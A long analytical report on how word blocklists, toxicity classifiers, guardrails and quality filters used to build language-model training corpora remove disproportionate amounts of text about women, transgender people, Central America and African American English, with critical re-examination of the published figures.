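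The odd Hatebase result may come from the same problem. Stranisci and colleagues attribute it to the list's lack of transgender vocabulary, which would explain why the list doesn't flag transgender mentions more often but doesn't obviously explain why it flags them less often. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each group, and Hatebase flags five in each. If the other filters flag another 83 sentences about cisgender people and 138 about transgender people, Hatebase's share of the flagged sentences is 5 in 88 (5.7%) for cisgender people and 5 in 143 (3.5%) for transgender people. These percentages match the audit's, even though Hatebase flags both groups at the same rate in this example.

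A similar check on the guardrails gives mixed results. If a guardrail flagged only sentences that the Shutterstock list also matched, and flagged the same share of them in every group, its flag rate would rise between groups by the same factor as the list's match rate. For transgender compared with cisgender mentions, the list's factor is 1.58. Qwen3Guard's factor was 1.57 and MD-Judge's was 1.46, so list matches could explain the whole gap for both. Llama Guard 3's was higher, at 1.77. For women compared with men, the list's factor is 1.30, and all three guardrails exceeded it, with factors from 1.34 to 1.55. The number of list matches therefore cannot fully explain the gap between women and men. The guardrails may flag text about women more readily, or the matching sentences about women may be more explicit.

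The benchmark gives some support to the second explanation. Across the word lists and classifiers, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the most common occupation among Western women in the removed sentences was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common for Western women in the full sample. Men's occupations in the removed sentences resembled those in the full sample. So part of the gender gap probably reflects how much pornography on the web is about women. Men's removal rates may also be too high, because some of the matches may have been the name Dick.

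The audit's figures are also inconsistent. If every sentence was flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group must add up to at least 100%. They add up to 100.9% for transgender mentions, but only 77.3% for cisgender mentions and 76.9% for men, so at least 22.7% of the sentences mentioning cisgender people had no flag. The 72,659 flagged and 257,210 unflagged sentences add up to 329,869, but the researchers report a combined set of 308,308.

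The researchers may have counted 21,561 sentences in both sets. This is only a guess, but it would explain both discrepancies and mean that about 30% of the "flagged" set had no flag. Leaving out the unflagged sentences would raise the Shutterstock list's rate for cisgender mentions to at least 63%, which could halve its gap with transgender mentions. The direction of the result would probably stay the same, but its size is uncertain until someone recounts the sentences.

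### The Central American figures

The most extreme rates in the audit are for mentions of Central America, which includes Mexico in the United Nations scheme the researchers used.

| System | Central America | Eastern Asia | Western Europe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutterstock list | 99.3 | 82.2 | 46.4 |
| Hatebase list | 0.2 | 3.0 | 15.1 |
| Dolma classifier | 8.1 | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 95.9 | 51.8 | 6.5 |
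| MD-Judge | 65.9 | 59.9 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 98.7 | 82.7 | 37.9 |

For comparison, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26.2% of the mentions of all other regions combined. Stranisci and colleagues warn that filtering text about Central America could contribute to the geographical biases that other researchers have found in models' answers. The effect would depend partly on what the flagged sentences said.

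The researchers don't give a count for each region, but there must have been at least about 400 of these sentences, because a rate of 0.2% is impossible with fewer. The sentences don't seem to be racist attacks on Mexicans or other Central Americans, since the Hatebase list flagged almost none of them and HateBERT flagged only 0.4%.

Pornography fits the pattern better. Pornographic sites often use nationalities as category labels, so "Mexican" may appear in a string of sexual search terms. The Shutterstock list and the guardrails would flag such text, while a hate-speech filter would mostly ignore it. The high rates for Eastern Asia also support this explanation.

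Even so, rates this close to 100% would be surprising in varied text. Many of the sentences quite likely came from a few sites, or from one template repeated across hundreds of pages. The confidence intervals for the group rates would not show this, because they treat each sentence as independent. For the kappa scores, the researchers resampled whole documents, which accounts for similarity between sentences on the same page. They have released their data, so anyone could count the distinct sites behind the Central American sentences and read a sample. If a few pornographic sites supplied most of them, the rates would be very weak evidence of how the list treats ordinary writing about Guatemala or Mexico.

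### Whether people would keep the flagged text

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics undergraduates interning with the team, a man and a woman, whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students could then explain what harm might come from keeping or removing the sentence. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

The researchers chose extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and such sentences are likely to be borderline, so those error rates don't apply to the web as a whole. An estimate for ordinary web text would have to give these sentences less weight.

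The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences, for a kappa of 0.46. If they were about equally strict, each kept roughly 83% of the whole sample. So they were reluctant to remove much, whether or not the filters had flagged it. Showing that the filters choose badly would require comparing how often the students kept flagged and unflagged sentences.

Their reasons also show how much the decision to keep or remove a sentence depends on the standard used. They cited the sexualised selling of sex workers as a reason for removal in 41 cases, including an advert for webcam performers, and the visibility of sex workers as a reason for keeping a sentence in 22, including an advert for call girls in Hyderabad. A corpus builder might well discard both adverts as spam. The most common reason for keeping a sentence was practical information, cited in 76 cases. One of these was an explanation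 of how doctors examine warts, which the Dolma classifier had flagged but the Shutterstock list had not.

The students' verdicts don't necessarily contradict Dodge and colleagues, who found most of the removed "lesbian" and "gay" pages offensive or sexual. Dodge and colleagues described the content of whole pages removed by the Shutterstock list. The students decided whether to keep single sentences flagged by any of several systems, and they could find a sentence sexual and still want to keep it.

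## How much text in minority dialects do the lists remove?

The Shutterstock list removed 42% of the C4 pages that Dodge and colleagues classified as African American English (AAE) and 32% of those they classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. Many African Americans speak AAE, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. The classifier they used often mistakes other text, such as lists of rappers' names, for AAE, so 42% is not a reliable removal rate for AAE writing. Later evidence still suggests that the list removes AAE far more often than mainstream English. But AAE was very rare in C4 even before the list removed anything.

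### A dialect classifier built from tweets and census data

Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a classifier from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor's *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They did not try to work out who had written each page, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable.

Blodgett and colleagues started with 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million people posted from known locations in the United States in 2013. They matched each location to a census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and looked up the shares of its residents who were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They averaged these shares over each user's tweets as a rough guide to the user's background.

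From this data, the classifier learned four vocabularies, one for each group. For every word in a tweet, it estimates which vocabulary the word came from:

P(group | word, tweet) ∝ P(word | group) × P(group | tweet).

The first factor is how common the word is in the group's vocabulary. The second combines the groups already assigned to the tweet's other words with the census shares, which count as much as ten extra words. The average tweet had 9.4 words, so in training the neighbourhood mattered about as much as the tweet's other words. A text's AAE score is the estimated share of its words that came from the AAE vocabulary. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) notes that a tweet can score highly because of where its author lives or because it uses distinctive words. A web page has no neighbourhood data, so its score depends only on its words.

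The classifier ignores word order, but Blodgett and colleagues checked its scores against the use of AAE grammar. Three AAE constructions, such as "I be tripping", were 9 to 14 times as common in tweets by users with high AAE scores as in tweets by users with high White-aligned scores. These constructions were most common in tweets that scored between 0.7 and 0.8. Blodgett and colleagues suggest that the constructions were less common above that because the highest-scoring tweets were shorter.

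They did not do this check for Hispanic-aligned English. They set the Hispanic and Asian categories aside because they were unsure what the model had learned, and the "Asian" vocabulary included Spanish and other foreign words. The 32% figure therefore describes pages whose words were typical of tweets from Hispanic neighbourhoods, and it is much weaker evidence about a dialect than the AAE figure.

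### The removal rates in C4

Dodge and colleagues labeled each page with its highest-scoring category. Because there were four categories, a page can count as AAE when little more than a quarter of its words come from the AAE vocabulary. The fourth category, "other", lost 7.2% of its pages.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, later used the same classifier to count AAE documents in C4. They found 447,032 without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 166,428, or 37%. They may have selected documents slightly differently, since they also mention including those that scored above 0.3. Even so, 37% is about five times the loss for C4 as a whole.

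The removal rates Dodge and colleagues report are slightly inconsistent with C4's page counts. White-aligned pages make up 97.8% of the filtered corpus, so the four rates imply an overall loss of about 6.3%, while the page counts imply 7.3% to 7.6%. This discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between 6.2% and 42%.

Length probably doesn't explain the gap either, although longer pages are more likely to be removed. In samples that Deas and colleagues took from another corpus, RedPajama-v2, AAE-labelled texts were on average about a third shorter than White-aligned ones.

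A more serious problem is that some words affect both how a page's dialect is labelled and whether the page is removed. The list includes a form of the n-word that many Black speakers have reclaimed. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports that this word appeared in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of White-aligned ones. A page containing the word is therefore more likely to be labelled African American English (AAE), and it is also removed. A music review in mainstream English that quotes the word in a lyric could count as a removed AAE page.

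That one word could produce a very large gap. A 430-word page is about as long as 46 average tweets. If the word occurred independently at the two rates above, it would appear on 65% of such pages in the Black-aligned group and 7% in the White-aligned group. In practice, its uses cluster on some pages, so the true shares would be lower. A fairer test would delete all the listed words from a page before estimating its dialect.

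### What native speakers found in the labelled pages

Deas and colleagues asked three AAE speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics to check 1,054 of the C4 texts for identifiable features of AAE. The speakers agreed well on whether a text had any (a kappa of 0.75).

| AAE score | Documents in C4 | Share with AAE features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
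| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier was right less often when it was more confident. Many of the texts without AAE features were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. This is a plausible failure for a model based only on single words. Words shared by all varieties of English lower the score, and ordinary AAE sentences contain many of them, while a list of rappers may contain almost none.

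About 42% of these texts had AAE features, weighted by the number of documents in each band. The match with the removal rate is a coincidence. The check covers only the roughly 60,000 documents that scored at least 0.5. More than three-quarters of the documents that Deas and colleagues counted as AAE in C4 scored lower, and it is unclear how many of those were really AAE.

With so many wrong labels, the 37% loss alone is weak evidence of how much real AAE the list removed. If 42% of the labelled pages had AAE features, the list could have removed anywhere from none to 88% of them. But Deas and colleagues also found that AAE was more common among the removed texts they sampled than among the kept ones, so within the labelled set, the list removed texts with AAE features at a higher rate than mislabelled texts.

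Suppose the list removes 370 of 1,000 pages labelled as AAE. If half of the removed pages and 38% of the kept ones actually have AAE features, the list has removed 185 of the 424 pages with those features, or 44%. These shares are illustrative, and only about 260 of the judged texts came from removed pages, but correcting the labels would probably raise the removal rate for AAE in this set.

The errors make 42% unreliable as a removal rate for all AAE writing. The classifier misses AAE pages that use few distinctive words, and those pages may also contain fewer blocklisted words, so their removal rate could be much lower.

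### Grammar, lyrics and imitation

Deas and colleagues also ran software that detects 17 grammatical constructions of AAE, including the "be" in "He be driving" and the missing verb in "He at home". All 17 were less frequent in C4 with the list than without it. The missing verb was the most frequent construction before filtering but ranked much lower afterwards.

This is useful evidence because none of these constructions depends on an obscene word. It isn't fully independent of the dialect classifier, since the software searched only texts the classifier had selected. Deas and colleagues suggest that the change in order could mean the list affects speakers differently by region or class, but they did not test this.

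Some of the AAE in C4 is song lyrics. Nearly 15% of the labelled documents shared a run of at least eight tokens with a large collection of hip hop lyrics when the blocklist was not applied, and 12% did when it was. Deas and colleagues think they missed some lyrics because of altered spellings. But an everyday phrase can match eight tokens by chance, so these percentages could be too low or too high.

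These shares and the document counts imply that the list removed about half of the documents that overlapped with lyrics and 35% of the others. Lyrics therefore explain little of the overall 37% loss.

Other texts imitate AAE. The annotators judged that 51% of the texts they thought had AAE features in filtered C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker. They thought 70% of those were not written by a person. The rest included companies' social media posts, such as one telling readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". The annotators may have been too suspicious, since people in an earlier study judged 21% of AAE texts by human writers to be unnatural or probably not human. The annotators also found other varieties that resemble AAE in writing, such as Hawaiian Creole.

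The list did remove some text that AAE speakers might not want a model to learn from. The share of texts that the annotators judged inappropriate for a model to generate, or likely to reinforce stereotypes, was higher in C4 without the list than with it. Even with the list, they judged 28.9% of the AAE texts inappropriate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Many of these texts contained a disguised obscenity, such as "fuk", which the list doesn't match.

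These judgements support the list only weakly. The annotators' kappa was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes, so they agreed about stereotypes no more often than chance. Each annotator used a personal standard, as Deas and colleagues intended. When speakers disagree this much about which texts are harmful, they have no shared view for a list of banned words to match.

### How little AAE the corpora contain

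Deas and colleagues searched 12 mostly English corpora, but only samples of the four largest. The last column below shows their counts divided by the number of documents they examined.

| Corpus | Documents examined | AAE documents | AAE per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 2,684 | 34 |
| The Pile | 140 million | 109,333 | 78 |
| Dolmino | 165 million | 53,937 | 33 |
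| C4 | 365 million | 280,604 | 77 |
| C4 without the list | 395 million | 447,032 | 113 |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 1,143,244 | 118 |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 63,189 | 7 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 15,907 | 0.9 |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 3,119,429 | 125 |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 238 million | 317,178 | 133 |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 105 million | 11,673 | 11 |
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 176 million | 684,099 | 389 |
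| FineWeb (sample) | 38 million | 10,470 | 28 |

Some of these figures are doubtful. For Olmo-mix and RedPajama-v2, Deas and colleagues report shares equal to 20 and 180 per 100,000, which don't match their own counts. The RedPajama count also looks too low, because C4 is one of RedPajama's sources and has over four times as many AAE documents. All the figures include the classifier's errors.

Even so, a strict quality filter can remove much more AAE than the Shutterstock list does. Turning off the list raises AAE in C4 from 77 to 113 documents per 100,000. RefinedWeb, whose makers chose not to filter pages by the words they contain, has nearly the same share as C4 without the list. DCLM-Baseline has about a tenth of that share, and FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, has less than a hundredth. All of these corpora come entirely from Common Crawl, so the differences must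 come mostly from filtering and the choice of crawls.

A developer who wants substantially more AAE would need other sources. Even RedPajama-v2, which has relatively little filtering, has fewer than 400 AAE documents per 100,000. Deas and colleagues point out that transcripts of everyday AAE speech are not widely available online. They could match only 5% of the AAE texts to a list of popular websites, and most of those came from entertainment sites.

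Dodge and colleagues estimated where C4's English pages were hosted and found that India had 3.4% as many as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%. Hosting is a poor guide to where authors live, because many sites use foreign data centres. But a word list that removes one page in thirteen could not by itself cause differences this large.

Some AAE may disappear earlier, when developers discard pages that aren't in English. Blodgett and colleagues tested a popular language-identification program on tweets. It classified 13.2% of tweets by users with high AAE scores as not English, compared with 7.6% for users with high White-aligned scores. They read 300 tweets that this program or Twitter's own software had rejected, and only three were clearly in another language. C4 uses a different program, and web pages are longer than tweets, so the error there could be smaller. But the version of C4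 without the blocklist still has a language filter, so restoring the blocked pages would not restore any AAE lost at that step.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found that current models still answer reasoning questions less accurately in AAE than in mainstream English. A shortage of AAE training text is one possible cause.

### Sixteen automated filters

Trained filters, which developers could use instead of a blocklist, also tend to favour mainstream English. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on equal numbers of AAE-labelled and White-aligned texts from RedPajama-v2. The filters included language detectors, toxicity classifiers and quality filters, some of which use a large language model to rate each text. Thirteen of the 16 gave the AAE-labelled texts lower scores on average, making them more likely to be removed. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example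 of good text.

This result is uncertain. Deas and colleagues counted texts as AAE for this test if they scored at least 0.8, but in C4 their own annotators found AAE features in fewer than a third of the texts that scored this high. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the supposed AAE texts were lists of search terms, which a quality filter should reject. Average scores also don't show how many texts a filter would remove, since that depends on the cut-off a developer chooses.

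A second test used better examples of AAE, taken from transcripts of conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Of the 16 filters, 11 were more likely to keep conversations than either lyrics or tweets, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. But the test had no matching texts in mainstream English, so it can't show how much of a low score is due to dialect.

### Borrowed and translated lists

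Outside English, a list that fits a language poorly can remove a much larger share of its text. *mT5* (2020) reports that Google applied C4's rule to the 101 languages of mC4. But Shutterstock's repository has only 28 lists, so most of those languages probably had no word filter.

In Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words, the filter also matched listed terms inside common, inoffensive words. *UniMax* (2023) reports that Google researchers found this when they updated mC4 to train the umT5 models. They deleted every term that removed more than 10% of a language's documents, and the Chinese part of the corpus more than doubled, so the faulty terms had removed over half of the usable Chinese text. The researchers also let through a random 0.1% of documents with bad words so that models would see at least a few examples of each term.

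Translating an English list causes different mistakes. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a translation project that covers 200 languages, had people translate an English list of toxic terms. At first, the translators received no definitions and weren't told whether a word was a noun or a verb. Translators for languages added later received both and could suggest terms that an English list would miss. Automatic translation does worse. *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that software translated the English slang "piece of tail" as "pezzo di coda", an expression that doesn't exist in Italian. Native speakers then had to remove the terms that weren't clearly profanities.

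For *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues asked native speakers to check what the *No Language Left Behind* lists flagged in machine translations.

| Language | Flagged sentences | Wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 49 | 59.2% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 35.8% |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 5.9% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 0.9% |
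| French | 898 | 0.1% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0% |
| Catalan | 158 | 0% |

The researchers left out Igbo and Pangasinan because those lists had too many words that are toxic only in some contexts. The low error rates for French and Spanish may not hold for web pages, because the test sentences came from templates about people's identities, which often led the translation system to produce real insults. When the researchers tried the same lists on translations of more formal sentences, almost all the matches were wrong. They confirmed four toxic matches in Kinyarwanda, one in Simplified Chinese and none in the other languages.

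Even without translation, many entries are unreliable. *MuTox* (2024), a study of toxicity in speech, checked the English list from the same project. Of the 110 entries that matched something, only 59 were right more than 40% of the time. Mild insults such as "stupid" and "fool" matched often and were usually wrong, while slurs were usually right but caught little of the toxic speech.

Some developers adapt an existing list or write their own. *IT5* (2022), an Italian model, used a hand-picked part of Shutterstock's Italian and English lists and removed matching sentences instead of whole pages. *IndicLLMSuite* (2024) uses a list written for Indian languages and removes a document only when a high share of its words are on the list. A local list can still be too broad. Dutch speakers use the names of diseases as swear words, and the list for *Fietje* includes "pleuritis", the ordinary medical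 term for pleurisy, an inflammation around the lungs.

The ROOTS lists target pornographic spam. Laurençon and colleagues told native speakers to drop any word with a medical, scientific or everyday use, all insults, and all words for race or sexual orientation. Under these rules, an English list would exclude the reclaimed slur that makes AAE pages so likely to match Shutterstock's list. The ROOTS filter removed about 1% of documents in each language.

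## Do trained classifiers remove less harmless text than word lists?

Toxicity classifiers usually remove less harmless text than word lists, because at common settings they remove less text of any kind. In a benchmark that ran both on the same web text, the Shutterstock list removed about 2.6% of the mentions of named people, and none of the three classifiers removed more than 0.5%. But a developer can make a classifier remove a third of a corpus by changing one setting. Classifiers also reproduce the judgements of the people who labelled their training examples, and those people readily called African American English (AAE) offensive. Quality filters remove far more text than either lists or toxicity classifiers, but they keep most of the text that those two flag.

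### How people's choices enter a classifier

To build a toxicity classifier, a developer collects short texts and asks people to mark the toxic ones. Software learns which words and phrases go with each label, then gives new texts a score, usually between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold and removes whatever scores above it. The people who choose the examples, label them and set the threshold all affect what the classifier removes, just as the person who writes a list affects what the list removes.

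In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) document these choices for a corpus of three trillion tokens. They trained one classifier for hate and another for obscenity, using forum comments with labels such as "threat", "insult" and "obscene". The comments came from a dataset released by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. A comment labelled only "obscene" counted as harmless for the hate classifier and as unwanted for the obscenity classifier.

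They then tried two thresholds for removing individual sentences. At 0.4, the classifiers removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the web text, and at 0.0004, between 29.1% and 34.9%. Small test models generally did better on the more heavily filtered text, but the team chose 0.4 because they needed enough tokens. By comparison, the Shutterstock list removed 21% of C4's tokens.

A word list can also influence a classifier by determining which texts people label to train it. Davidson and colleagues, whose hate-speech corpus led to the refined Hatebase list, found their tweets by searching for 1,000 terms from the original list. Crowdworkers then labelled about 25,000 of those tweets.

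A classifier can penalise a word that nobody chose to list. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation, explains that if a word for a group appears mostly in abusive training examples, the classifier learns to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026), Jigsaw found this in early tests of its own classifier, which scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. The Shutterstock list, which omits "gay", would have kept that sentence.

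### Seven filters on the same text

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on their samples from Common Crawl: the two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters. The toxicity classifiers were Perspective, a free scoring service from Jigsaw; profanity-check, which the makers of the Pile corpus had used; and a classifier from Dolma. The researchers set the threshold at 0.8 for Perspective and profanity-check.

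Each quality filter was trained to tell 50,000 good documents from 50,000 random web pages. The good documents came from Wikipedia for one filter and, for the other, from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

The table shows the percentage of mentions each filter removed. The researchers use "post-colonial" for people of non-Western origin and for some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

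| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutterstock list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Wikipedia quality filter | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| OpenWebText quality filter | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

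Nobody checked which of the removed sentences were harmless, but the totals suggest that the classifier removed fewer harmless mentions than the word list. Across all four groups, the Dolma classifier removed about 0.42% of mentions and the Shutterstock list about 2.6%. Even if every one of the classifier's removals was a mistake, the list would have removed more harmless mentions unless at least 84% of its own removals were correct. That is unlikely for a list whose most frequent matches were "dick" and "sex". Under C4's rule, the list would remove even more harmless text, because C4 removes the whole page where the benchmark removed only a sentence.

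The refined Hatebase list removed about as much text as the Dolma classifier, so their totals don't show which removed more harmless text. The totals also don't measure how much harmful text each filter missed, which matters because a classifier that flagged nothing would remove no harmless text.

The classifiers removed fewer mentions of women than the Shutterstock list did, but two of them had a larger relative gap between women and men. The Dolma classifier removed mentions of Western women at 3 times the rate for Western men, and profanity-check at more than 4 times, compared with 1.8 times for the list. As with the list, pornography probably explains part of the gap. Of the five filters meant to catch harmful text, the list had the largest gap in percentage points.

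The classifiers also flagged different sentences. Perspective flagged 459, and profanity-check flagged 90% of those too. But the Dolma classifier flagged 2,649, and profanity-check flagged 35.8% of those. Either at least one of Dolma and profanity-check was often wrong, or they were detecting different things. Either way, a developer who chooses between classifiers is deciding what content to remove, much like one who chooses between word lists.

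The quality filters were no substitute for a word list or a classifier, because they were more likely to keep flagged text than ordinary text. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences, but 90.5% or 93.5% (the paper gives both figures) of those that a list or classifier had flagged. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. One possible reason is that a long article about a film can contain a listed word and still read like Wikipedia.

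All these figures are for text about people with Wikidata entries, most of whom are well known. Writers, politicians and actors dominate the sample, which has nearly four mentions of men for each mention of a woman. The benchmark doesn't measure how the filters treat text about people who aren't famous, or text that refers to a group without naming anyone.

### Annotators and dialect

The benchmark did not test dialect. The best-known evidence on dialect is older and comes from tweets. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on Davidson and colleagues' labelled tweets. Among tweets that the crowdworkers had not marked as offensive, it wrongly labelled 46.3% of the AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of the White-aligned ones. It also missed 7.9% of the White-aligned tweets that workers had marked as offensive or hateful,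 compared with 1.1% of the AAE ones.

These groups come from the same word-based dialect classifier that Dodge and colleagues used on C4, so obscene words may again inflate the gap. But Sap and colleagues also tested tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. On average, the offensiveness classifier gave tweets by African Americans a 20.0% probability of being offensive, and tweets by white people 13.5%. That gap is much smaller and doesn't depend on guessing dialect. Reading it as bias still assumes that the two groups' tweets were equally offensive.

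Part of the problem was in the labels. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers, three-quarters of whom were white, whether tweets could offend anyone. Without further information, the workers answered yes for 42.5% of the tweets in African American English. The figure for the same tweets fell to 33.1% when workers were told the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have answered no because they didn't want to seem prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily correct.

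Choosing annotators by race might not fix this. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as racist, but their race made no difference. Annotators with more traditional values were also somewhat more likely to find vulgar posts offensive (a correlation of 0.25). *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* reports the same bias in classifiers trained on five separately labelled sets of tweets, so the bias did not come from one careless team.

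Classifiers take context into account, but in many of them a single word can still change the score a lot. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. The Shutterstock list also includes "ass", so a classifier may be no better than the list for this kind of sentence.

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found a similar gap in toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments. Ghimire ran it on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 in mainstream English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the others, and the classifier flagged more of the AAE tweets at every threshold between the extremes. Ghimire treats all the flagged tweets as mistakes, although some were surely abusive. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so most would pass at any ordinary threshold.

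Soldaini and colleagues checked their own classifier for dialect bias, which few developers report doing. They compared Reddit comments from forums devoted to different countries and found that the share marked toxic never differed by more than 5% between any two. They concluded that there was little or no bias, but the test compared national varieties of English and did not cover AAE. If 5% means percentage points, the result could also be consistent with a large relative gap, such as 4% of comments flagged from one country and 8% from another.

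### What quality filters treat as good writing

The main choice in building a quality filter is which texts to use as examples of good writing. OpenAI trained its filter for GPT-3 to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. The articles are all the same kind of amateur writing, but they come from places with very different levels of wealth.

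Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools and from richer, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, the average score rose by 1 percentage point for each doubling of local home values and for each 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. Articles from entirely urban counties scored about 7 points higher than those from entirely rural ones. Combined, the estimates put an urban school where 60% of adults have degrees about 12 points ahead of a rural school where 15% do and homes cost a quarter as much.

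Together, the social factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. Gururangan and colleagues did not control for topic when they compared schools, so some of the differences linked to social factors may come from what students chose to write about.

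Their other tests give more reason to doubt that the filter measures quality. It gave similar scores to news sites that fact-checkers rate as reliable and to those they rate as unreliable. For essays from an English exam, the question a student answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's grade did. Among Pulitzer-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and non-fiction. Soldaini and colleagues cite this work when they call the criteria behind such filters "inherently ideological".

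Filters can remove some people's writing more often than others' even without labelled examples or a list of obscenities. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, extracted what the owners said about themselves, and ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. One filter, a set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, removes pages for their length, repetition, symbols or lack of common words.

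| Site or owner | Share of pages removed by the Gopher rules |
| --- | --- |
| Fashion sites | 47% |
| Law sites | 19% |
| Jewellery designers | 42% |
| Counsellors | 16% |
| Eastern Asia | 31% |
| Northern Europe | 26% |

The differences among topics and among jobs are much larger than those among regions. Lucy and colleagues read some pages from heavily filtered topics and found that those with low English scores were often lists of product names, which had probably accompanied pictures. Removing such lists does little harm to a language model. The researchers did not try to identify anyone's race or gender, so the study doesn't show whether these rules treat women or minorities differently.

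A classifier can also pick up an accidental feature of its reference texts. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a quality filter whose reference collection happened to contain shorter texts than the web sample, so the filter learned to score short texts higher. Gururangan and colleagues found the opposite in the GPT-3 filter, where doubling an article's length raised its score by about 9 points.

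### Language models as graders

Many developers now ask a large language model to grade a sample of pages, then train a small classifier to copy the grades across the whole corpus. *From Data to Device* describes using a Mistral model to grade pages from 0 to 5 for educational value for ELMOD, the German phone model. The person who writes the grading prompt has much of the influence that annotators used to have. The scores may still not match the prompt's criteria. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its "educational" score enough to get it into the corpus.

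Arnett and colleagues used a similar method to build Celadon, a toxicity classifier for old books and newspapers. An existing classifier had given high toxicity scores to texts with many capital letters and to harmless uses of words such as "army" and "fear". They labelled 15 texts by hand on five scales, covering violence and four kinds of prejudice, and used them to refine a prompt for Llama 3.1, which then labelled two million texts. They trained Celadon on about 640,000 of those.

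They did not tell the human annotators or the model to count slurs as evidence, because they wanted the classifier to detect prejudice rather than vocabulary. They also planned to delete less by keeping mildly toxic texts in the corpus with a warning and having a language model rewrite the most toxic ones. Rewriting avoids losing a whole document, but a rewritten newspaper is no longer a historical source.

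The team chose Llama partly because it agreed best with human annotators on 15 labelled texts. Claude 3 Haiku graded more harshly than the annotators, and GPT-3.5 graded more leniently. With only 15 texts, a couple of different examples could have led the team to choose another model, making the two million labels stricter or more lenient.

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, found a way to filter without labelled training examples. They wrote "trigger phrases", short statements of the views they wanted to remove, such as a white supremacist slogan. For each document *d* and trigger phrase *t*, a language model calculated

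log P(*t* | *d*),

the log of the probability that the phrase would come next after the opening of the document. A high value suggests that the document expresses similar views, even if it uses none of the same words. The filter removes a document if its highest value for any phrase is above a threshold.

Eleven of the company's staff then checked a sample. They judged 9.43% of the documents flagged for removal harmful and 83.16% harmless, or about nine harmless documents for each harmful one. Another 5.86% discussed hateful views or argued against them. Of the documents the method would have kept, 0.66% were harmful. If the flagged documents were the top tenth of the ranking, as the description suggests, the method flagged about 61% of the harmful documents. The final threshold was stricter and removed only 3.7% of the data, so a larger share of the documents it removed may have been harmful.

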